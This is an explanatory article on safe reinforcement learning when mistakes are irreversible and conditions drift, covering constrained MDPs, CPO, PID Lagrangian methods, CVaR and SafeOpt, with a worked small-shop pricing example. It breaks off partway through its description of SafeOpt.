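# Safe reinforcement learning without resets in changing, high-stakes settings, and what exploration costs small businesses

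## Why trial and error is dangerous when mistakes are permanent and conditions change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. In each state, the agent picks an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward) and moves to a new state. Nobody tells it which action is right, so it has to learn from the rewards by trying actions, including some that turn out badly. A bad action in a video game wastes a few seconds, but when an agent makes decisions for a helicopter, a hospital or a small firm, one bad action can cause a failure that can't be undone. Conditions also change, so what the agent learned last year may now be wrong.

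### The standard model, and a shop to try it on

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that this assumption can always be met by including the whole history in the state, though the state then becomes unwieldy. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation, and learning means improving the policy. If actions affect only the immediate reward and not the next state, the problem is called a bandit.

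A hypothetical shop has 100 visitors a day. Thirty of them each buy one item for $14. The item costs the shop $4, so the shop earns $10 a sale and $300 a day. Fixed costs such as rent and wages take $280 of that, leaving $20. The shop holds $20,000 in cash. If a program sets the price, its action is the day's price and its reward is the day's earnings. The state includes the cash, the stock, the season and perhaps the number of remaining regular customers. The present policy is to charge $14.

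The shop has little room for error. If it gets 28 buyers instead of 30, it only breaks even. With no buyers, its cash would run out in 71 days, and earning it back at $20 a day would take 1,000 days.

If 28 visitors would still buy at $16, the shop would earn $336 a day and its profit would rise from $20 to $56. If only 20 would buy, it would earn $240 and lose $40 a day. Trying $16 to find out is exploration, which means taking an action to learn about it instead of taking the best action known so far. Charging $14 again is exploitation. Every reinforcement learning algorithm has to divide its time between the two, and one that only exploits can stay at a mediocre price forever.

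### Regret, and what resets do for it

The price of learning has a standard measure. Regret is the reward an agent gives up while learning, compared with a stated reference policy. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, use the best possible policy as the reference. Write g for the long-run average reward of that policy and r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards the agent actually collects. Over T steps,

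Regret(T) = (g − r₁) + (g − r₂) + … + (g − r_T).

Regret includes losses from avoiding a better option as well as from trying a worse one. If $16 would bring in $336 a day, a shop that never tries it accumulates $36 of regret daily, or $13,140 in a year. If $14 is the best price and $16 brings in $240, each day of the experiment adds $60. Theorists mostly study how regret grows with T. When it grows more slowly than T ("sublinear" regret), the average loss per step shrinks toward zero and the agent eventually performs about as well as the reference. An agent whose regret grows in proportion to T keeps losing about the same amount per step on average.

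Most algorithms with a sublinear guarantee rely on some feature of the problem that makes learning easier. The most common is a reset, which returns the agent and its surroundings to a starting state so that it can try again. In an episodic MDP, this happens every H steps. Osband and Van Roy scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so even the worst mistake loses at most H in total reward before the agent restarts with what it has learned. This makes optimism a sensible strategy. The algorithm can treat every untried action as promising, try it, and drop it if the results are poor.

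Theorists who study learning without resets usually assume that the agent can always get back to where it was. Osband and Van Roy list several versions of this assumption. In an "ergodic" MDP, the agent can reach any state from any other under any policy. In a "communicating" MDP, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second, though the agent may have to find it. A "weakly communicating" MDP also allows some states that the agent eventually leaves for good. (Several authors use "ergodic" for the second of these.) Under all these versions, the agent may take a long time to recover from a mistake, but the loss is finite and hardly affects the average reward over a long enough run.

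The field's famous successes met these conditions. Gazi and colleagues cite the agent that beat champion human drivers at Gran Turismo, a realistic racing simulator. It trained entirely in simulation, where crashes do no damage, then raced with a fixed policy in a game whose rules and physics did not change. They argue that reinforcement learning becomes far harder without plentiful practice or a stable setting.

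### Mistakes that last

An irreversible action leaves the agent unable to return to some earlier states. The standard example, from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), is a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover on its own after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel criticize researchers for presenting reachability as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. They write that most physical systems would break before an algorithm had explored them to any reasonable extent.

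Mistakes can also be permanent without physical damage. Gazi and colleagues discuss health apps that learn when to send a person a prompt. A run of badly timed prompts can lead the person to delete the app, which ends the learning. The shop faces a similar risk, because a customer who feels cheated may never come back, even if the price returns to $14.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show when an agent should take a slower route to avoid a permanent mistake. The agent can reach its goal in 10 time steps by crossing thin ice, or in 20 by walking around. If it crosses, it has a 0.5 probability of falling through halfway and staying stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, compared with 20 for the detour. The planners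 the paper criticises still choose the ice because they predict a single future for each plan, and that future is an average of crossing and falling in which no fall appears.

The 50 appears in that sum only because the episode ends. With 50 steps, the detour is worth taking whenever the chance of falling exceeds 25%. With 1,000 steps, the threshold drops to about 1%. If the episode never ends, any fixed chance of falling, however small, eventually justifies the detour.

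*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where someone permanently wrecks the robot on an average of one trip in a hundred. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip against 80 for the safe route, but only if every trip starts with a working robot, which amounts to a reset after each wreck. A single robot on the direct route completes an average of 99 deliveries before it is wrecked, earning 8,910 points. On the safe route, it passes that total on trip 112 and keeps earning.

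Baumann and colleagues also give an example in which nothing breaks. A player starts with 100 and stakes all of it on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% a round, yet one head and one tail, in either order, turn 100 into 90. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible players is about 13,000 because a few win enormous amounts, while the typical player has roughly half a unit left. When researchers trained a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm on a version of this game in which the agent chooses how much to stake, its policies still lost money over time. Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise the average, which an investor with a thousand shops might reasonably care about, but the owner of one shop has only one sequence of days and may never see that average.

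### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

So far the agent has known the odds, and avoiding permanent mistakes has been a matter of prudence. A learning agent doesn't know the odds, so even a prudent one can't be sure of avoiding such mistakes. Osband and Van Roy make this argument with a three-state example.

The agent begins in a starting state with two actions, neither of which it has tried. One action leads to Heaven, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. The other leads to Hell, which gives 0. The agent can never leave either state once it enters. It may know all of this except which action leads where.

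Any algorithm picks action 1 with some probability p. If action 1 leads to Heaven, the algorithm lands in Hell with probability 1 − p, so its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p) × T. If action 1 leads to Hell, its expected regret is p × T. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Tossing a coin gives the best worst case, and even then regret grows in proportion to T. More computing power or better statistics would not help, because the agent has no data before it acts and no use for data afterwards.

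Suppose the agent could also stay where it is for a known, modest reward, as the shop can by charging $14. It could then avoid Hell, but it still could not guarantee sublinear regret, because an agent that always stays put misses Heaven whenever it is available. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that the agent cannot neglect an untried action, because it might lead to paradise, but cannot risk it either, because it might lead to disaster.

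The same structure appears in ordinary operations problems. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) studies a decision-maker who allocates resources to a stream of requests, and each choice changes the state of the system. Without a condition that keeps the relevant states reachable under the best policy, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret across all cases. Even with that condition, an algorithm can fail if it starts without knowing which group of states the best policy settles into. The paper constructs two cases such that every algorithm has regret proportional to T − 1 in at least one of them.

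Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) have a broader result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, about agents that eventually act optimally in every environment a computer could simulate. To guarantee this, an agent has to keep trying everything forever. Assuming that no course of action yields near-perfect reward forever, they prove that, with probability 1, every conceivable event either happens or becomes permanently unreachable for the agent. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer even get itself destroyed.

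It is less clear how much this should worry a shopkeeper. The theorem covers agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and a pricing program can rule out many. Still, the theorem suggests that better engineering alone will not remove the danger, which comes from demanding optimal behaviour in every environment with no prior knowledge.

### Assumptions that escape it

Any guarantee of good results in such a setting therefore depends on an extra assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort these assumptions into three groups: errors are recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or help is available.

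The most common approach by far is to assume that errors are recoverable, either because the agent can be reset or because it can always find its way back. Another version of this approach changes the scoring, so that the agent is judged only on whether it does as well as possible from its current state, not against a policy that went to Heaven. An agent in Hell passes this test because every action there is equally useless. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defends this kind of scoring. It counts a wrong first choice as one error rather than a loss of T units of reward, arguing that one should not blame somebody too much for a decision made with too little information. This is a fair way to judge the agent's competence, but it is not much use to the agent's owner. Plaut and colleagues reject it for high-stakes work because a robotic vehicle cannot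 make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

The shop can recover from some mistakes but not all. At any price above the $4 cost, the worst possible day is one with no sales, which loses $280, or 1.4% of the cash. The shop can easily absorb one such day but not 72, and it may not win back the customers who left without buying.

Prior knowledge can be strong or weak. If the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic, it has nothing dangerous left to learn. With weaker knowledge, it may know only one safe policy and depart from it carefully. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, assume less prior knowledge than most. Their agent sees a situation and either commits to an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always yields exactly 0, while committing can yield at most 1 but may lose any amount. They assume that the policy does well in one familiar situation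 and that its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. The second assumption is especially important because it lets the agent infer something about an action's result before trying it. For the shop, a price of $14.50 should produce roughly the same sales as $14, but sales at $25 are hard to predict.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that such caution is sometimes necessary but not always sufficient. If very unfamiliar situations occur often enough, an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit algorithms do this, since they start by trying each option once. If every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. The agent then has no safe place to start exploring, and the sensible course is to abstain every time.

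Help comes from a mentor, a person or system that shows the agent on request what it would do in the current state. In Heaven or Hell, the mentor supplies the missing fact, so the agent doesn't have to gamble to learn it. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor's performance instead of perfect performance. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, so this measure still counts the whole loss.

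### Why drift makes it worse

Everything above assumes an environment that doesn't change. Drift, or non-stationarity, is change over time in the environment's dynamics, rewards or costs. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) classifies it by scope (which parts of the problem change) and driver (what makes them change). The shop's supplier might raise the cost of the item, customers' tastes might shift, or a rival across the street might run its own pricing program. Baumann and colleagues note that other learners make an environment look unstable to an agent even when the environment's underlying rules stay fixed.

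In a world that doesn't change, an agent can explore for a while and then use what it has learned. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a popular algorithm that draws a plausible guess about each action from its current beliefs and takes the action that looks best under those guesses. As evidence accumulates, the guesses vary less and the frequency of exploratory actions falls to zero. The tutorial advises that an agent should never stop exploring if the system drifts. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Precup, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning problems as those in which the best agents never stop learning.

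What an agent learns by trial and error can become outdated when conditions change. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a simple model in which an agent chooses between two coins of unknown bias, and at every step there is a fixed chance that a new coin replaces an old one. If a shop similarly faces a 1% chance each day that its customers' willingness to pay changes completely, a price test from 69 days ago has only an even chance of describing today's customers. The shop also has about 100 days, on average, to profit from what it learns in a test, and the test uses up some of them.

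Drift sometimes calls for fewer experiments rather than more. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) defines durability as how long a piece of information stays useful, and shows that it can differ between actions. If an action's average reward changes every ten steps, learning it on the ninth is almost no use. Ordinary Thompson sampling ignores durability, so it explores to learn things that will soon be out of date. *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (2026) similarly questions methods that explore to identify the current best action, since a different action may be best by the time they find it. According to the Thompson sampling tutorial, a modified version of the algorithm should cope only if conditions change little in the time it takes to find a good action. A shop with 100 visitors a day collects evidence slowly, so it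 may well not meet this condition.

Permanent mistakes and changing conditions are more dangerous together than separately, because the shop has to keep experimenting and any experiment could ruin it. Suppose each round of experiments carries a 1% chance of ruin. If conditions stayed the same, the shop could run five rounds, accept a total risk of about 5%, and stop. If conditions change enough to require a new round every 100 days, the shop must run 73 rounds over twenty years, and its chance of surviving them all is about 48%. That chance keeps falling toward zero as the rounds continue, unless the shop can keep making each round safer than the last.

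Refusing to experiment does not remove the risk either, because a safe action can become unsafe as conditions change. Charging $14 covers the shop's fixed costs today. But if daily visitors fall from 100 to 90 and the same share of them buy, the shop has 27 customers and earns $270 before fixed costs. It then loses $10 a day without having changed its price.

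## Constrained reinforcement learning: setting a limit on expected harm

A shop that wants to learn has to accept some risk of loss, and its owner has to decide how much. One approach is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the owner picks a measurable kind of harm, such as money lost, and sets a limit on the expected amount. The agent then earns as much reward as it can while keeping expected harm within that limit.

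### The constrained MDP

The model behind this idea is the constrained MDP, which is an MDP with one or more costs whose expected total must stay below a limit. Eitan Altman set out the theory in the book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as low delays and high throughput. At each step t, the agent now receives a cost cₜ as well as a reward rₜ, so a policy π has two totals:

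J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen under the policy, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. With d as the limit, the agent's problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

When the task comes in episodes of H steps, theorists usually drop the discount and simply add up the H steps.

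For the shop, let the cost be the money it loses in a day, or zero if it doesn't lose any, and let the limit be an average of $50 a day. Charging $16 meets this limit even if only 20 visitors buy, since the shop then loses $40. If the price is so high that nobody buys, the shop loses $280, so the agent may charge that price on up to 17 days in every hundred if the shop loses nothing on the other days.

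A simpler idea is to subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward, but the right penalty is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a smaller safe zone. A penalty of 1 per unit of harm left total harm very high, while a penalty of 5 kept harm low but the robot never learned to earn any reward. A limit is often easier to state. The owner of a delivery robot can probably say how many scrapes a month are tolerable, but not how many deliveries one scrape is worth.

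A budget works best for harms that add up. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) gives the example of wear on a robot's parts. Twice as much wear is roughly twice as bad, and a week of light wear makes up for a week of heavy wear.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

If the agent knew all the probabilities, rewards and costs of a finite constrained MDP, it could find the best policy by linear programming. The unknowns would be how often to take each action in each state, and both totals are simple weighted sums of those frequencies. A learning agent doesn't have this information, and large problems have too many states anyway. The usual alternative is the Lagrangian method, which searches for the right penalty during learning:

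L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, is the penalty per unit of cost above the limit. A "primal-dual" algorithm alternates between improving the policy and correcting the multiplier. It runs the current policy, estimates its reward and cost, changes the policy to increase L, and then sets

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (C(π) − d)),

where α is a small step size. Suppose α is 0.01 and the shop's limit is $50. If the policy loses $90 a day on average, λ rises by 0.4 each round, and losses weigh more heavily every time the agent revises its policy. If losses then fall to $30, λ drops by 0.2 a round and the agent becomes bolder.

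Under suitable conditions the process converges to a policy that meets the limit, but many policies along the way may break it. Stooke and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier, which is a running total of past excesses. It keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, and it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. By then the penalty is too heavy, so the cost falls well below the limit, the multiplier shrinks, and the cost climbs again. In one of their examples, the cost and the multiplier both oscillated throughout training.

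### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues tried to prevent these swings by checking the limit at every update. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), repeats the following steps.

1. Run the current policy πₖ and record what happens.
2. Estimate each action's advantage A, which is how much more reward it brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Estimate its cost advantage A_C in the same way.
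3. Look for the new policy with the highest average A that meets two conditions. Its predicted cost, C(πₖ) + E[A_C]/(1 − γ), must be at most d. It must also lie in a "trust region" around the old policy, which means that the average difference between their action probabilities (the KL divergence) is at most δ.
4. Shrink the proposed change until the recorded data satisfy both conditions.
5. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, make a change that only reduces cost.

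The trust region matters because the data come from the old policy and say little about a very different one. CPO also uses a multiplier in step 3, but calculates it afresh each time, so no backlog builds up. In the worst case, the cost after an update obeys

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. This is a loose bound. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400 × ε. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is useful only when ε is below about 0.07.

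CPO did much better than this in simulation. It held the cost close to the limit on every task, while the primal-dual method often overshot or undershot it. In the circle task, the primal-dual method looked roughly safe until about iteration 350. The four-legged robot then learned to run, and its costs rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

The bound covers an ideal update, but the practical version of CPO uses approximations, so it may break the limit during training, as Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) point out in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm runs enough episodes before each update to ensure, with a chosen probability, that a safe policy leads to another safe policy. That probability applies to a single update. At 99% per update, the guaranteed probability that 100 updates are all safe is only about 37%.

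Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, reshape the trust region so that it contains only safe policies. In practice, their method still needs a recovery step, which *CSPO* (2026) describes as reducing the constraint cost whenever the current policy turns out to be unsafe.

### Steadying the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues kept the simpler primal-dual method and changed how the multiplier reacts. They borrowed PID control, a standard engineering technique that responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. After each round, the algorithm takes the latest cost C and computes

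Δ = C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

D = max(0, C − previous C)

λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × D).

The user chooses the three K values. If K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary multiplier. Suppose the limit is 50, I starts at zero, and the cost jumps from 40 to 70. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, the PID multiplier rises immediately to 2 + 0.2 + 3 = 5.2, while the ordinary one reaches only 0.2. If the cost then falls to 45, the PID multiplier returns to zero immediately, while the ordinary one is still at 0.15.

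They tested this on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from 2019 in which robots move toward goals on a floor scattered with hazards. The proportional term (K_P) damped the swings and the derivative term (K_D) removed the initial overshoot. Raising K_I alone also stopped the swings, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less. *Saute RL* (2022) later found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning.

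Researchers have largely moved from Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium, a maintained successor from 2023. Results on such benchmarks transfer only partly to a setting without resets. In Safety Gym, touching a hazard counts as harm but doesn't necessarily hinder the robot, and a new episode begins after 1,000 steps. Some training runs took 40 million steps, which is as many decisions as a shop that sets one price a day would make in about 110,000 years.

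### When safe episodes pay for unsafe ones

Experiments show how an algorithm behaved on particular tasks. For a guarantee, theorists prove limits on two sums over K episodes. One is regret, measured here against the best policy that respects the limit. The other is violation, the amount by which the agent's cost exceeds its limit during learning. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, proved that both can grow more slowly than K, using either linear programming or a Lagrangian method. They also stressed that the linear programming guarantee is stronger. The difference lies in how the violations are added up:

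weak violation = sum over episodes of (C(πₖ) − d)

strong violation = sum over episodes of max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

In the weak sum, an episode below the limit counts as negative and cancels an episode above it. Suppose the expected loss under the shop's policy alternates weekly between $90 and $10 a day. The weak violation is zero after every pair of weeks, even though the expected loss is $40 a day over the $50 limit half the time. Regret can cancel too, because a policy that breaks the limit may earn more than the best safe one.

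Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, argue that the weak sum fails to capture safety during learning. They show that primal-dual methods do swing from one side of the limit to the other in practice, and that the ordinary versions failed to achieve sublinear strong regret in simple simulated tasks.

They fix this by adding τ × (entropy of π + λ²/2) to the Lagrangian, where τ is a small positive number. The entropy term favours policies that keep some randomness, and the squared term holds the multiplier down. Together they give the problem a single solution that the algorithm moves toward instead of circling. This produced the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with sublinear strong regret and violation, but both bounds grow as K^0.93. At that rate, halving the guaranteed average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. In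 *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) had already proved bounds that grow as √K, for which halving takes only four times as many episodes, but their algorithm was slow to compute.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents a method that reduces strong violation further by aiming below the real limit by a safety margin. The margin starts large and shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number, so it always exceeds the remaining estimation error. Total strong violation then stays nearly constant however long learning continues. The tradeoff is that the regret bound grows as T^(5/6) over T episodes, faster than the √T that other methods achieve.

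The nearly constant bound can still be large, because the proof allows for the largest possible violation in every episode up to a threshold that grows with at least the ninth power of the episode length. For episodes of five steps, the ninth power is almost two million. In experiments on random problems with 20 states and five actions, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too cautious. The algorithm then kept violations near zero, which supports the basic idea but does not test the version with the guarantee.

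Many guarantees cover a mixture, meaning a policy drawn at random from all those the agent used in training. A mixture can meet the limit on average even if half of its members break it. Firms normally install one policy, so recent work aims for "last-iterate" guarantees, which apply to the final policy. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends these guarantees to problems with too many states to list. For small problems, it also reduces the number of episodes needed for an error of ε from order ε^(−14) to order ε^(−6), so halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes instead of 16,384.

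### Staying within the limit in every episode

A stricter standard permits no violation in any episode, including the first. An agent that knows nothing cannot meet this standard, so algorithms that meet it start with a policy known to be safe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) presents an algorithm that runs this policy until the agent has enough data to certify that similar policies are also safe. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to large state spaces where rewards and transitions have a linear structure.

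Among the policies that would meet the limit even on the worst plausible estimate of harm, their agent chooses the one with the highest plausible reward. At first there may be no such policy, so the agent runs the known safe policy whenever its uncertainty about that policy is too large. In a simplified one-step version, the number of rounds in which it does this grows only with the logarithm of K. With high probability, the full algorithm never breaks the limit, and its regret grows as √K.

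Charging $14 is a natural safe policy for the shop. The guarantee depends on how far that policy stays below the limit, which Kitamura and colleagues call ξ. Their regret bound is proportional to 1/ξ, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can avoid this factor.

A limit can also apply to each step instead of the whole episode. Kitamura and colleagues consider this too strict for some tasks, since a drone may briefly use a lot of power as long as it never drains its battery. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) bounds the number of episodes in which the agent takes any unsafe action. The proof looks at the first unsafe action in each episode. The agent must have reached that point by acting safely, and it can choose a given unsafe action there only a limited number of times before it has enough data to rule that action out. This guarantee would be enough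 for a robot that sometimes knocks over a cup, but not for Moldovan and Abbeel's helicopter, where even one unsafe episode is unacceptable.

### Why a thin margin needs more data

The distance between the safest possible policy and the limit also affects how much data an agent needs. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, compare two goals for problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Under "relaxed feasibility", the final policy may fall short of the best reward by up to ε and exceed the limit by up to ε. This takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, the same as learning without a limit. Under "strict feasibility", the final policy may not exceed the limit, and learning takes on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the distance from the safest policy to the limit.

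The extra factor comes from the safety margin. To be sure of meeting the limit d, the agent aims for d − Δ. Following the safest policy a fraction Δ/ζ of the time would lower expected harm by Δ and give up at most H × Δ/ζ in reward. To keep that loss below ε/2, Δ can be no larger than ζε/(2H). The agent must then estimate expected harm to within Δ instead of ε, and the data it needs grow with the inverse square of the error. Replacing ε with Δ in SAH³/ε² gives the strict figure, apart from a constant. Since this result matches a known lower bound, no algorithm could avoid the extra factor.

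If the shop loses nothing by charging $14, ζ is the full $50 a day. But if it has only 80 visitors a day, 24 of whom buy, and no other price does better, it loses $40 a day. ζ is then $10, so the shop needs 25 times as much data, and it collects that data more slowly because it has fewer visitors. Learning safely is therefore hardest for firms whose losses are already close to the limit.

"Strict" here describes the final policy, which is again a mixture of policies. During learning, Liu and colleagues measure violation with a sum in which staying below the limit at some times can offset exceeding it at others. Their bounds, like the others above, assume that the environment does not change.

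### A limit that permits ruin

Even an agent with no violations in any episode only keeps its *expected* cost below the limit. The shop can meet a limit of $50 a day on average and still lose $18,250 once a year. If the program also orders stock, it could lose that much on a single order of about 4,560 items at $4 each if nobody bought them. The shop would have $1,750 left, enough for six days without sales. Losing $50 every day would total the same over a year, but the owner would notice and could stop it.

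The timing of such losses is also uncertain. Suppose the policy has a 1 in 365 chance of this $18,250 loss each day. Its expected loss is exactly $50 a day, so its strong violation is zero and it passes every test described so far. Yet it has about a 26% chance of two or more such losses within a year, and two would bankrupt the shop. Discounting can further understate the danger. With γ = 0.99 per day, an $18,250 loss that occurs a year from now counts as only about $466.

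Maximising reward also favours using the whole budget whenever riskier actions earn more reward. In the experiments by Achiam and colleagues, CPO pushed the cost almost to the limit. Tightening the limit reduces the allowed loss only in proportion. At $5 a day, the shop could still lose $18,250 once every ten years.

The owner could instead make bankruptcy the cost, with a value of 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected cost is then the probability of bankruptcy, which is the right quantity to limit. But the methods above estimate cost from experience, and the agent would see a cost of zero every day until the shop failed.

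### Limiting the worst outcomes

Several methods replace the average with a measure of how bad things can get. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst share q of outcomes. For a random cost X, it equals

CVaR(X) = the minimum over η of { η + E[max(0, X − η)] / q }.

The best η is the threshold where the worst outcomes begin, and the second term adds their average excess over it. For the shop, let q be 1%. The $18,250 loss happens on fewer than 1% of days, so the threshold is zero and CVaR is $50/0.01 = $5,000. A CVaR limit of $280, the cost of a day without sales, would rule out the policy. *TRC* (2023) builds CVaR into a trust-region method similar to CPO.

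CVaR is still an average, so a limit on it permits ruin that is rare enough. A limit of $280 allows the shop to lose its entire $20,000 once every 7,143 days, or about 20 years, if it has no other losses. CVaR is also hard to estimate, because at the 1% level it depends on only the worst three or four days a year.

An "almost-sure" constraint is stricter still. It requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1, so low costs in some possible futures cannot offset a breach in others. *Saute RL* handles this through state augmentation, which adds the remaining cost budget to the state. It subtracts each cost as it occurs and replaces the reward with a heavy penalty once the budget runs out. The agent can take risks while plenty of the budget remains and become more careful as it shrinks. An ordinary policy cannot do this because its state does not include the cost accumulated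 so far.

*Saute RL* reports the following training results for a simulated car that drives to a goal past hazards. The last two columns give the costs that 90% and 99% of episodes did not exceed.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR Lagrangian | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
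| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

PID control lowered the average cost by almost a third compared with no constraint, but made the worst episodes worse. CVaR removed most of the costs but left a few bad episodes. Sauté removed nearly all of the costs but earned about 5% less reward. Its average cost was still 0.22, so some episodes went wrong, as one would expect of an agent that learns about the penalty partly by incurring it.

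The shop could treat its cash as the budget, with profits topping it up. The agent could then test prices freely while the reserve is large, since a bad price loses at most $280 a day. It could rule out the order for 4,560 items whenever the cash would not comfortably cover $18,240. Both decisions rely on knowing the worst possible loss in advance, which the owner can easily calculate for a day's sales or a stock order. But the owner does not know how many regular customers a price rise would drive away for good, and tracking the budget cannot provide that figure. The agent therefore needs other evidence that an action is safe before first trying it, which methods based on safe sets try to provide.

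## Acting only where safety has been certified

A safe set contains the actions or states that current evidence certifies as safe with high probability. The agent acts only inside this set and widens it as evidence comes in. The argument for this approach is that limiting average harm is not enough when a single failure can't be undone. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert point out that a policy may pass through unacceptable states even if it satisfies a constrained MDP, whose limit applies to an average.

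Not every problem needs such a strict standard. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, say that a few robot crashes may be acceptable for the sake of faster learning if each crash only spoils one trial. If a failure would destroy the robot or harm a patient, the agent should avoid it with very high probability from the first trial onward.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method of this kind. SafeOpt applies to bandit problems, where an action affects only the immediate reward. Each action x has an unknown expected reward f(x), and an agent that chooses x observes f(x) plus noise. The agent has to find a good action without ever choosing one whose f(x) is below a threshold h.

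The agent must start with at least one action known to be safe, called the seed. It also needs information about how the rewards of similar actions are related, or it could never leave the seed. SafeOpt represents this information in two ways.

One is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses the results so far to produce an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every action, including untried ones. The standard deviation is small near actions the agent has tried and larger further away. SafeOpt turns these into a lower and an upper bound:

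l(x) = μ(x) − √β × σ(x)

u(x) = μ(x) + √β × σ(x)

The factor β must be large enough that, with probability 1 − δ, every true reward stays between its bounds for the whole run. If new data would widen an interval, SafeOpt keeps the narrower one.

The other is a Lipschitz limit L, the most that the reward can change per unit of distance between two actions. If x earns at least l(x), then an action x′ at distance d must earn at least l(x) − L × d. SafeOpt therefore certifies x′ when

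l(x) − L × d ≥ h.

Suppose the shop's records show that charging $14 earns at least $295 a day on average. The break-even point is $280, and the owner is confident that daily earnings change by at most $20 for each $1 change in price. The shop can move the price by up to (295 − 280)/20 = $0.75 without falling below break-even, so SafeOpt certifies every price from $13.25 to $14.75.

Each round then goes as follows.

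1. Update the bounds with the latest result.
2. Add every action that the rule above now certifies.
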